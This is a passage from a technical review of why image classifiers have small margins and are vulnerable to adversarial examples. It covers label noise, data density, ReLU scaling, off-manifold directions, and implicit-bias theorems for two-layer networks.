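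This work leaves little doubt that fitted label noise can reduce margins. A later paper, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), likewise finds that overfitting noise greatly increases adversarial risk, even when the true function is robust. It is less clear whether the distance to the nearest mislabelled sample explains the size of the effect. Noise rate and density enter the formula for that distance in the same way, so experiments that vary the noise rate also test the predicted effect of density.

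Paleka and Sanyal made this comparison using earlier results for a DenseNet, a type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10. To reach an adversarial error of 80%, an attacker needed changes of about 0.004 per pixel when 10% of labels were wrong, but only about 0.001 when 70% were wrong. A sevenfold rise in noise made the required change four times smaller. In 20 dimensions the formula predicts a factor of only 1.1. It gives a factor of four only if the data has about 1.4 dimensions, which is not credible for photographs. The estimate is rough because they read the values off a graph, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.

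They suggest that the way networks fit a mislabelled sample accounts for the difference. Suppose all the data lies on a horizontal line in the plane. A network could fit a mislabelled sample with a very narrow strip of the wrong label that widens just above the line, like a T. Clean samples along the line would then be just below a region with the wrong label, even if the mislabelled sample is far away.

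A small experiment by Paleka and Sanyal gave some support to this picture. They flipped about 10% of the labels in a set of 50 samples with three features, the third of which hardly varied, and trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on it. A change of less than 0.04 in the third feature could alter nearly every prediction. When only the other two features changed, a change that small could produce a wrong label only in much smaller areas around the mislabelled samples. If large networks behave the same way, label noise reduces margins over such wide areas that local density may matter little.

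### Where the wrong labels are

The scaling argument also assumes that labels are equally likely to be wrong everywhere. The distance to the nearest mislabelled sample depends on the local density multiplied by the local noise rate. If one region is ten times as dense as another but has a tenth of the noise rate, mislabelled samples are equally common in both, and the distance to the nearest one is no longer linked to density.

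Paleka and Sanyal show that the harm from label noise can depend heavily on where the noise falls. In their example, half of the data lies in $A$ intervals on a line and the other half in a much larger number $B$ of intervals of the same length. With $A = 10$ and $B = 10{,}000$, each crowded interval holds 5% of the data and each sparse one 0.005%. If labels are flipped at random across the whole dataset, every classifier that fits them leaves a substantial share of inputs vulnerable. If the same expected number of flips falls only in the sparse intervals, a classifier can fit them all and leave only about $A/B$ of inputs vulnerable, ignoring constants and logarithms, because few inputs lie near any one mislabelled sample there. Those few are no safer than inputs near a mislabelled sample in a crowded interval.

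An attacker who could choose which labels to flip would therefore pick points in dense regions. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random flips are nearly as harmful. With a training set larger by a logarithmic factor and alterations twice as large, random flips make at least half as many inputs vulnerable as chosen flips do. Random samples mostly come from dense regions, so random flips tend to land there too.

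Human labelling errors seem to be distributed differently from random ones. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, in which three people had labelled each image. The majority label was wrong for about 9% of CIFAR-10 images and 40% of CIFAR-100 images. Networks that fitted these human errors were more robust than networks that fitted random errors at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the networks that fitted human errors were almost as robust as a network trained on the clean labels.

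The images that people mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when trained without it. Paleka and Sanyal infer from this that the images lie in the sparse tail of the data. The evidence is indirect, since the score does not measure density. But if they are right, real label noise is concentrated in sparse regions, where it does the least to bring the boundary close to samples in dense regions.

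The training method also matters. In another experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, the data filled separate circles of different sizes in the plane, each with one label. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly but left very small margins around many of them. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs, gave larger margins around the large circles but misclassified some small ones. Sanyal and colleagues describe the large circles as high-density regions, and on that reading the larger margins contradict the view that dense regions lie near the boundary. However, if the samples are spread evenly over all the circles, the large circles contain more samples but are no denser, so the experiment may show an effect of cluster size instead.

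### Scaling an input in a ReLU network

None of this explains why isolated samples should be far from the boundary. For that, the view can draw on a property of ReLU networks, a common type whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Most such networks also add a constant, called a bias term, at each layer. Without these constants, doubling the input doubles the output of every unit, and more generally

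$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 0$$

The order of the class scores therefore never changes along a ray from the origin, and the decision boundary consists of whole rays. If the change $\delta$ moves $x$ to the boundary, then $\alpha\delta$ moves $\alpha x$ to it, so the margin of $\alpha x$ is at most $\alpha$ times that of $x$. Running the argument backwards from $\alpha x$ to $x$ shows that it is also at least that large. Hence

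$$d(\alpha x) = \alpha \, d(x)$$

For instance, if the score difference is $3x + 4y$, the point $(4, 5)$ is 6.4 from the boundary and the point $(8, 10)$ is 12.8 from it.

If most training inputs have roughly the same length, an input ten times as long has few or no neighbours, and its margin is ten times that of a typical-length input in the same direction. It is therefore isolated and far from the boundary, whatever the training data looked like nearby. This is the strongest argument that isolated points lie far from the boundary, because it is exact and needs no assumption about labels.

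However, the scaling argument applies only to inputs that are isolated because they are long. An unusually short input may also be isolated, but its margin shrinks with its length, and at the origin all the class scores are tied at zero. Many inputs are isolated because their direction is unusual, such as an image with a strange arrangement of bright pixels, and the argument doesn't apply to them. Even for long inputs, the margin doesn't grow relative to the input's length.

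Bias terms make the relation approximate. In a network with biases, scaling the input by $\alpha$ gives $\alpha$ times the scores that the original input would get if every bias were divided by $\alpha$, since each layer passes the common factor on to the next. The biases therefore matter less as $\alpha$ grows, and the proportional relation returns only for inputs with very large norm.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a related result for networks with biases. Along almost every ray from the origin, a ReLU network's confidence in one class approaches 100%. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, within which its scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. A ray eventually enters one region and stays there, and from then on the score differences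 grow steadily. This requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region.

This theorem concerns confidence, which depends on the output margin, and does not address the distance to the boundary. It also requires inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. An image whose brightest pixel is 0.8 can be scaled up by at most a factor of 1.25 before it stops being valid. Some researchers also rescale every image to the same length before training, so no image is a longer copy of another and the scaling argument cannot separate isolated images from crowded ones.

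Hein and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, and they also tested networks on inputs within the valid range. They compared the average confidence of ordinary networks on test images and on smoothed random noise, which is far from any photograph or digit.

| Training set | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
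| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The networks were less confident on the remote images in all four cases. Multiplying random images by a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST, and between 8 and 28 for the other datasets, did raise confidence to 99.9%, but most of the results were no longer valid images. After Hein and colleagues moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%. So scaling can produce high confidence on valid images too, but these were artificial images with pixel values pushed towards the ends of the valid range.

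Even far from the training data, a classifier's confidence depends on its type and training. When Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise and slightly altered noise, only 3.4% of the rescaled images for CIFAR-10 still got a confidence above 95%, and test error barely changed. They also prove that a radial basis function network gives all classes nearly equal confidence on inputs far from the training samples, because its scores fall toward zero as the distance to those samples grows.

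## The view that features and direction matter more than density

Almost every natural input to an ordinary image network has an adversarial example close by, and that must include inputs in both dense and sparse regions of the data. A third view is therefore that the cause is the network's sensitivity to certain directions. The class scores change quickly when the input moves in those directions and hardly change when it moves in others. If every input can move in a sensitive direction, every input is close to the decision boundary, and the local density of the data matters little.

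### The gap between classes is wide

Margins would have to be small if images of different classes were nearly identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether they are in four image datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which consists of some of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For every training and test image, they computed the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

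| Dataset | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the gap as 3 to 7 times the usual attack radius. That range fits the first three datasets, but the ratio for Restricted ImageNet is 36. The minima exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN.

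A nearest-neighbour classifier's margin at each training point is at least half the distance to the nearest point of another class. On CIFAR-10, it would therefore give every training image a margin of at least 0.106, more than three times the radius at which attacks on ordinary networks usually succeed. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if all possible inputs of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the class with the closest member is correct everywhere within $r$ of the data. They acknowledge that a finite dataset cannot establish this condition, because similar images from different classes may exist but be rare.

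The measurement also limits what label noise can explain. It uses the dataset's labels, including the wrong ones, so even a mislabelled CIFAR-10 image is at least 0.212 from every training image with a different label. A mislabelled neighbour that far away does not force a margin below 0.031. If label noise does produce such small margins, the cause must be how the network fits the noise, as Paleka and Sanyal suggested.

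### Margins along chosen directions

Suppose the boundary is flat and an input is at distance $m$ from it. If the input can move only in a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest path, it reaches the boundary after a distance of

$$\frac{m}{\cos\theta}$$

In a space with $D$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change in a random direction must be roughly 55 times as long as the margin to reach the decision boundary. This is why random noise can be harmless to a network that a tiny adversarial change would fool.

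*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* uses this dependence on direction to identify which features determine the boundary's position. It does so by running DeepFool with changes allowed only in a chosen set of directions. The first test used artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which the two classes differed in one direction and the other 99 contained only random noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified every test sample correctly.

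| Directions allowed | Median distance to the boundary | Range for the middle 90% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| The one that separates the classes | 2.50 | 1.74 to 3.22 |
| The other 99 | 12.36 | 4.85 to 31.60 |
| Three chosen at random from all 100 dimensions | 27.90 | 17.21 to 80.61 |
| Three chosen at random from the other 99 | 102.0 | 30.68 to 229.5 |

The boundary was close in the direction that separates the classes and much farther in the others. In this dataset, samples of the same class all have the same value in the separating direction, so noise alone determines which of them are crowded and which are isolated. Noise has little effect on the distance to the boundary. Density should therefore be a poor predictor of margin here, although the experiment did not measure it.

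Nobody knows in advance which directions separate the classes in real images, so the study split the images by frequency. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small for low-frequency changes and large for high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the margins were much more even across frequencies, which suggests that the network used features at all of them.

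Two further experiments make it unlikely that this pattern is merely a property of the networks. In one, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, though the pattern did not reverse exactly. In the other, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The network trained on these images was insensitive to high-frequency changes and had larger margins in those directions.

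A margin in one direction can also depend on small changes to the training data in other directions. Adversarial training on ImageNet increased margins most at high frequencies, even though the ordinary network's margins there were already much larger than the changes used in training. If margins depended only on the distance between training samples, such small changes should have made little difference.

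### The boundary moves closer during training

Training doesn't change the images or their density in pixel space, so any change in margins during training must have another cause. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average margin of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average margin rose sharply after the first epoch (one pass through the training set), then fell, and it kept falling in later epochs, when error rates were already low.

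They found the same trend on MNIST, but left the detailed CIFAR-10 results for a later version of the paper. They measured margins with DeepFool, which gives only upper bounds, so part of the decline could come from the attack working better late in training.

Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains the shrinking margins, because the test error was still falling while the margins shrank. They also doubt that the networks were too small to combine high accuracy with large margins, because adversarial training led to a very different result with the same architectures. When they replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial examples, the average margin declined only slightly on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it rose a little and ended nearly twice as high as with ordinary training.

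The same images, with the same neighbours, can have margins that differ by a factor of two depending on how the network was trained, so density cannot determine the absolute size of a margin. Density could still affect which images have larger margins than others within one network.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

If natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, most directions lead away from it, and the training set contains almost no information about how the network should behave there. A linear example shows how this can shrink margins. Suppose one feature $x$ determines the class, which is red if $x$ is positive and blue if it is negative. There are also $c$ other features, $z_1, \dots, z_c$, which are zero in every training sample. The score difference is

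$$x + w(z_1 + \dots + z_c)$$

Because the extra features are always zero in training, the weight $w$ affects no training prediction, and gradient-based training leaves it at its initial value. The margin of a training sample is

$$\frac{|x|}{\sqrt{1 + c w^2}}$$

If $w$ is 0.5, a sample at $x = 1$ has a margin of 1 with no extra features, 0.20 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000. The distances between training samples are the same in all three cases, so their density relative to one another doesn't change.

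Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, define codimension as the dimension of the input space minus that of the data manifold, which is the number of unused dimensions. They placed two classes on concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each, and kept adding dimensions in which every point was zero. A boundary halfway between the circles would give every sample a margin of 1. Averaged over 20 training runs, ordinary networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew.

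A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled nearly all the altered points correctly at every codimension. The comparison somewhat favours this classifier, because the attack was designed to fool the network. On MNIST, an attack aimed at the nearest-neighbour classifier succeeded. Still, the classifier has a geometric advantage on well-sampled data, because moving straight away from the manifold increases the distance to all samples and usually leaves the nearest one unchanged.

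They also measured the angle between each adversarial change and the directions perpendicular to the circle. With a codimension of 1, 10, 100 or 500, between 88% and 97% of changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a step straight from one circle towards the other is also perpendicular to the first. The angle therefore doesn't show whether a change moves towards the other class or into the unused dimensions. With a codimension of 500, even a random change would nearly always be within 10 degrees.

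Density did matter in another of their experiments, which used adversarial training on two parallel square surfaces. Increasing the number of training samples from 450 to 1,682 and then to 6,498 made the network more robust, particularly at low codimension. Adversarial training controls the labels only in a ball around each training sample. More samples mean more balls, but the balls cover very little of a high-dimensional space. The squares have sides of 20. In 500 dimensions, the theorem of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell implies that balls of radius 1 around 450 samples cover at most 0.7% of the region within a distance of 1 from the surfaces. With 6,498 samples, the limit is about 10%. The nearest-neighbour classifier was more robust with 450 samples than the adversarially trained network was with 6,498.

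Where density has an effect in this experiment, it increases robustness, contrary to the view that dense regions lie near the boundary. But the experiment compares whole training sets, not crowded and isolated samples within one set.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a model of the whole boundary. Suppose that all natural images lie on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube. In their model, the boundary between two classes is a second, nearly horizontal sheet that almost coincides with the first, rather than the vertical wall one might expect to cut the first sheet along a line. The boundary has shallow dents, or dimples, that take it just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. A small vertical step therefore takes any image across the boundary.

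In this model, training produces this shape in two stages. The boundary starts far above the images in some places and far below them in others. Training first pushes it past the images on the wrong side, which gradually brings it close to the sheet everywhere. After that, the boundary only has to bend slightly up or down near each image. This is easier than fitting a vertical wall between many scattered clusters, because a dimple in one place doesn't interfere with one elsewhere. When Shamir and colleagues trained a network to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, the average distance to the boundary fell in the first epochs and then stayed roughly constant.

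Shamir and colleagues say that the smallest adversarial changes to different images of cats have very similar lengths. In the model, this is because the boundary runs just below any cluster of cats and roughly parallel to it. If so, a cat in the dense middle of the cluster is hardly farther from the boundary than one at its sparser edge.

To test whether adversarial changes leave the manifold, they approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. They searched for adversarial examples along the approximate manifold and perpendicular to it. They also divided the length of each unrestricted adversarial change by the length of its component along the manifold. A high ratio means the change is close to perpendicular.

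| Dataset | Mean distance along the manifold | Mean distance perpendicular to it | Ratio for adversarial changes | Ratio expected for random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.87 | 0.305 | 5.59 | 4.89 |
| ImageNet | 0.849 | 0.152 | 5.5 | 6.48 |

The boundary was 3.5 to 6 times closer when the search left the manifold. That supports the claim that direction matters, but the ratios give the model less support. A random change is also nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold, because most directions are. Adversarial changes were more perpendicular than random ones only on CIFAR-10. The results on the other two datasets fit a simpler explanation, that the network is sensitive to directions throughout the input space and not especially to those that leave the manifold.

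The results were clearer on artificial data. When the manifold was curved, the ratio was 33 in one experiment and 18 in another, compared with about 5 for random changes. When the manifold was flat, the ratio was almost exactly 1, so the adversarial changes stayed on it. This last result also shows that the linear example above does not apply to every trained network, because the response to unused directions can be negligible.

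A boundary can run close to all the data without having a large area or a complicated shape. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate the boundary's area, which in high dimensions they call its volume. The region within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a surface with area $A$ has a volume of about $2\epsilon A$, so they draw random points, make a one-step attack of size $\epsilon$ on each, and estimate the area from the share of points that change label.

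They applied the method to networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Among convolutional networks, a type designed for images, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate. The relationship was less stable among fully connected networks. This is consistent with the finding that margins fall as a network learns, because a smooth boundary can have a small area and still be close to every image.

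Burfitt and colleagues sample the neighbourhood of the training data as one region, which pools crowded and isolated images. Comparing the two reliably would require separating them and using a different attack. The researchers noticed that after long training, gradients at points far from the boundary were often so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which leaves the one-step attack with no direction to follow.

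### Two spheres with uniform density

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a dataset in which density cannot explain differences between samples of the same class, because each class is spread evenly over a sphere. The two spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

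Even so, an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The points in such a sample are all isolated yet close to errors, so they are a counterexample to the claim that isolated samples generally lie far from the boundary.

The distance of 0.18 is unsurprising, because the spheres are 0.3 apart and even an ideal boundary halfway between them would be only 0.15 from every point. The errors on the inner sphere do need explaining, because the network appears perfect in ordinary testing. Gilmer and colleagues found no such errors in two dimensions. Their attack also found none in other cases below 100 dimensions, though it may have missed some.

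A simpler network shows how such errors arise. Its boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network classifies both spheres perfectly only if every $\alpha_i$ is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, but the network still made no mistakes on 20 million random points.

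At a typical point on the inner sphere, each $z_i^2$ is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, in which values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is too high. If that coefficient is 1.2, the sum reaches 1.2 where the axis meets the sphere, and the network assigns the point to the outer sphere. The point is vulnerable because the network is wrong in certain directions, regardless of how many samples are nearby.

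Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every classifier. If a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions, and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives a distance of about 0.10. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area is close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area extends almost to the equator.

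Real images vary more in some directions than in others, so the limit is much weaker for them. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues chose a direction in which the images vary greatly and treated the 1% of images at one end as hypothetical errors. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.6. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the data doesn't force its errors to be that close. When they chose a direction in which the images hardly vary, the average distance was 0.084, although the set contained only 0.01% of the images. A boundary can therefore be close to nearly all the data and misclassify almost none of it if it cuts across a direction in which the data hardly vary.

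### Where ordinary mistakes and adversarial errors fall

If off-manifold directions account for most adversarial examples, reducing the network's sensitivity to them should show whether some samples are still more vulnerable than others. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this with artificial images of curves, where the task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program generates each curve from a list of numbers, its latent code, and can calculate the correct label. They changed the code until the correct label changed to estimate each image's distance from the true boundary between the classes.

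A network trained on 66 million images classified 98.75% of test images correctly. About 6% of all test images, but 53% of those it misclassified, were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance tested. Its ordinary mistakes were therefore mostly on difficult images, in which the curve nearly crosses itself or only just does.

Adversarial pixel changes of length 0.15 reduced accuracy to 12.9%. The images on which these attacks succeeded were about as far from the true boundary as images in general. Kindermans and Staats conclude that almost any image is vulnerable, however easy it is. But if an attack succeeds on most images, those images will inevitably resemble the whole test set. Easy images could still have larger margins than hard ones, with all of those margins below 0.15.

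When the attack could change only the latent code, so that the result was always a valid curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on images with random noise added to the pixels, which gave it labeled examples slightly off the original manifold. Its accuracy under the pixel attack was 92.8%. Most of the remaining adversarial errors, like ordinary mistakes, were on images close to the true boundary.

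The defence worked much better here than similar training did in earlier work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The amount of data and the perfect labels probably helped. Doubling the height and width of the images also made the noise-trained network slightly less robust to a change of the same size per pixel. Even so, the experiment suggests that off-manifold sensitivity can hide differences between samples, since an image's difficulty predicted its vulnerability well once training had reduced that sensitivity. Difficulty does not measure density, however, because a curve that nearly crosses itself may have many or few similar curves around it.

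### Small margins and unequal margins

The main objection to this view is that it explains why margins are small on average, but not why some samples have larger margins than others. In the linear example, 100 unused features reduce every margin by a factor of about five, but a sample at $x = 3$ is still three times as far from the boundary as one at $x = 1$. If density predicted the margin before the extra features were added, it would predict the margin equally well afterwards.

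Margins vary widely in practice. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed a distance for one image that was 12 times the distance for another. Mickisch and colleagues found that correctly classified and misclassified images still had different margins after adversarial training. The average margin of misclassified Fashion-MNIST images fell during that training, while the overall average stayed fairly stable. Sensitivity to certain directions would explain such differences only if it varied between samples.

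The arrangement of the samples can still matter even when the shortest path to the boundary leaves the manifold. Suppose two samples from different classes are a distance $D$ apart along the manifold, and the score difference changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between them. Perpendicular to the manifold, it changes at a much faster constant rate $g$. The score difference is positive at one sample and negative at the other, so its two absolute values add up to at most $LD$. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the distances from the samples to the boundary in the perpendicular direction, then

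$$m_1 + m_2 \leq \frac{L}{g}\,D$$

This is the earlier limit for samples with different labels, multiplied by $L/g$. If $g$ is 50 times $L$, samples 2 apart have perpendicular margins that add up to at most 0.04. This limit is tiny but still proportional to the distance between the classes, so density could affect the margins as before, by bringing samples with different labels closer together.

The argument assumes that $L$ and $g$ are the same everywhere. For reasons unrelated to $D$, isolated samples could have larger margins if the scores change more slowly around them, or smaller margins if the scores change faster. Averages over a whole dataset cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can the spheres, where every sample of a class is equally crowded.

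## What theory shows for clustered data

In common image datasets, the distance between classes is several times the size of the changes that fool an ordinary network, so many boundaries could fit the training set with a wide margin. Which boundary a network learns depends on its implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to select certain solutions among the many that fit the data. Theorists have worked out this bias for simple datasets made of tight, widely separated clusters. In their results, the boundary runs through empty space, as low-density separation requires, but much closer to the clusters than necessary.

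### Orthogonal clusters

Suppose there are $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, and all the samples of cluster $j$ sit exactly at its centre $\mu_j$. Every centre has length $\sqrt{d}$ and is at right angles to all the others, so any two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. Each cluster has a single label $y_j$, which is 1 for red and $-1$ for blue, and half the clusters are red. One linear classifier uses the sum of the signed centres as its weights:

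$$w = \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j \mu_j$$

At the centre $\mu_i$, every term except the $i$-th vanishes, so the score is $y_i d$ and the label is correct. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{kd}$, so the distance from each centre to the boundary is

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

A nearest-centre rule gives each input the label of the closest centre. Its boundary is halfway between centres with different labels, at a distance of $\sqrt{2d}/2 = \sqrt{d/2}$ from each. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, the distance from a centre to the boundary is 10 for the sum of signed centres and about 71 for the nearest-centre rule. With two clusters, the two distances would be the same.

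The difference arises because the linear classifier adds up many small contributions. The shortest path from a red centre to the linear boundary subtracts 1% of every red centre and adds 1% of every blue one. The input keeps 99% of its own centre, which contributes $0.99d$ to the score. The other 49 red centres together contribute $-0.49d$ and the 50 blue ones $-0.50d$, so the total is zero. The nearest-centre rule still gives the same answer, because the altered input is 10 from its own centre and about 140 from the others.

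In this example, the sum of signed centres gives the largest margin of any linear classifier. A ReLU network could match the nearest-centre rule by bending its boundary around each cluster. The theorems below explain why training doesn't produce such a network.

### Clusters of unequal size

Clusters of equal size cannot be used to compare crowded samples with isolated ones, so the following calculation varies the sizes. It is an illustration with a linear classifier, not a theorem about networks.

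Logistic regression minimises the sum of $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x})$ over the training samples. If the weights start at zero, every sample has the same influence on the first gradient step, so each centre is weighted by its number of samples $n_j$. After that step, the distance from centre $j$ to the boundary is

$$\frac{n_j \sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{n_1^2 + \dots + n_k^2}}$$

Suppose 99 of the 100 clusters contain 100 samples each and the last contains one. The centres of the large clusters are about 10 from the boundary, and the single sample is 0.1 from it. All of them are 141 from their nearest opposite-class neighbour, so the hundredfold difference comes only from the number of samples. The isolated sample is nearer the boundary, contrary to the view that isolated samples lie far from it.

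The difference disappears if training continues forever. Soudry and colleagues showed that, for linearly separable data, logistic regression converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution. *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Gao, 2018) restates and builds on this result. With orthogonal centres, the maximum-margin solution weights every centre equally, however many samples it has, and all the distances are 10.

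Convergence is very slow, however, because the weights grow only with the logarithm of training time. With orthogonal centres, each cluster's score changes independently of the others. If the steps are small, the absolute score $s$ of a centre with $n$ samples satisfies

$$s + e^s = 1 + n\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate times the number of steps times $d$. Solving this for both kinds of cluster gives the distances during training.

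| Training time $\tau$ | Distance of a crowded centre | Distance of the single sample |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10.05 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 10.04 | 4.98 |
| 10,000 | 10.03 | 6.68 |
| $10^{10}$ | 10.02 | 8.35 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 |

The single sample covers half the distance fairly quickly, but moving from 6.68 to 8.35 takes a million times as much training. In this example, the single sample would be closer to the boundary after a training run of ordinary length, although the theory predicts no difference in the limit.

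The result also depends on the isolated sample being unlike all the others. Suppose its inner product with one crowded cluster is $0.1d$ instead of zero. The cluster then affects the sample's distance after the first step more than the sample itself does. If the cluster has the same label, its 100 samples raise that distance from 0.1 to 1.1. If it has the opposite label, the isolated sample ends up on the wrong side of the boundary, at a distance of 0.9.

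A cluster's density also depends on how spread out its samples are. If each sample is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, the sample's distance to the sum-of-centres boundary is $\sqrt{d/k}$ plus a Gaussian term with the same standard deviation. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, about 95% of the samples in a cluster with $\sigma = 1$ are between 8 and 12 from the boundary, compared with between 9.8 and 10.2 in a much denser cluster with $\sigma = 0.1$. The average distance is 10 in both, so density affects only the spread of the margins, as in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes.

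### What training converges to in a two-layer network

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that trained ReLU networks with a single hidden layer have almost the same weakness as the linear classifier. Their data come from $k$ clusters with equal probability, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma \leq 1$ around each centre. The centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly orthogonal. The number of clusters must also be small enough. If $\rho$ is the largest absolute inner product between two centres and $\nu$ stands for $4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d$, the condition is

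$$10k(\rho + \nu + 1) \leq d - \nu + 1$$

These constants make the condition hard to satisfy. With $\sigma = 1$ and exactly orthogonal centres, even two clusters satisfy it only in more than about 1.4 million dimensions. The example with 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions satisfies it only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.0024. The theorem is therefore best read as describing how the distance scales in very high dimensions.

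The proof starts from an earlier result by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky on where training ends. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If gradient flow brings the average loss on $n$ training samples below $1/n$, every sample is on the correct side. From then on, the direction of the weights $\theta$ converges to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every } i$$

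Here $f_\theta$ is the network's score, positive for red and negative for blue. The literature calls this a maximum-margin problem, where "margin" means the output margin relative to the size of the weights. For a linear classifier without an intercept, maximising this margin also maximises the smallest input margin, because a point's distance to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. For a network with a hidden layer, the two margins can be very different.

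In the example with 100 clusters, one network uses one neuron for the sum of the red centres and a second neuron for the sum of the blue ones. Another network, which Frei and colleagues construct, has one neuron per cluster, each with a negative bias so that it responds only to its own cluster. If both networks are scaled to give 1 at the red centres and $-1$ at the blue ones, and the weights are divided between the layers to make the objective as small as possible, the objective is about 0.14 for the first network and 100 for the second. The first network has the much smaller objective even though its boundary is only 10 from every centre. Gradient flow can stop at a stationary point that doesn't minimise the objective, so the comparison explains the tendency but doesn't prove it.

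Frei and colleagues prove that every such stationary point is vulnerable. They require at least $k \ln^2 d$ training samples, or about 8,500 in the example, and at least a share $c$ of the clusters in each class. With high probability, the network then classifies nearly all new samples correctly, but a change of length at most

$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 k}}\right)$$

alters nearly all of those predictions. The notation hides a constant factor. In contrast, their network with one neuron per cluster withstands any change up to $\sqrt{d}/8$. The gap between the two widens as the number of clusters grows.

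The harmful change is a multiple of the signed sum of the centres, as in the linear example. Apart from its sign, it is the same for every input and every network training might converge to, whatever the network's width. This is because neurons with a positive output weight have a large component along every red centre, and neurons with a negative output weight have a large component along every blue centre. Moving against all the centres at once therefore changes the score quickly.

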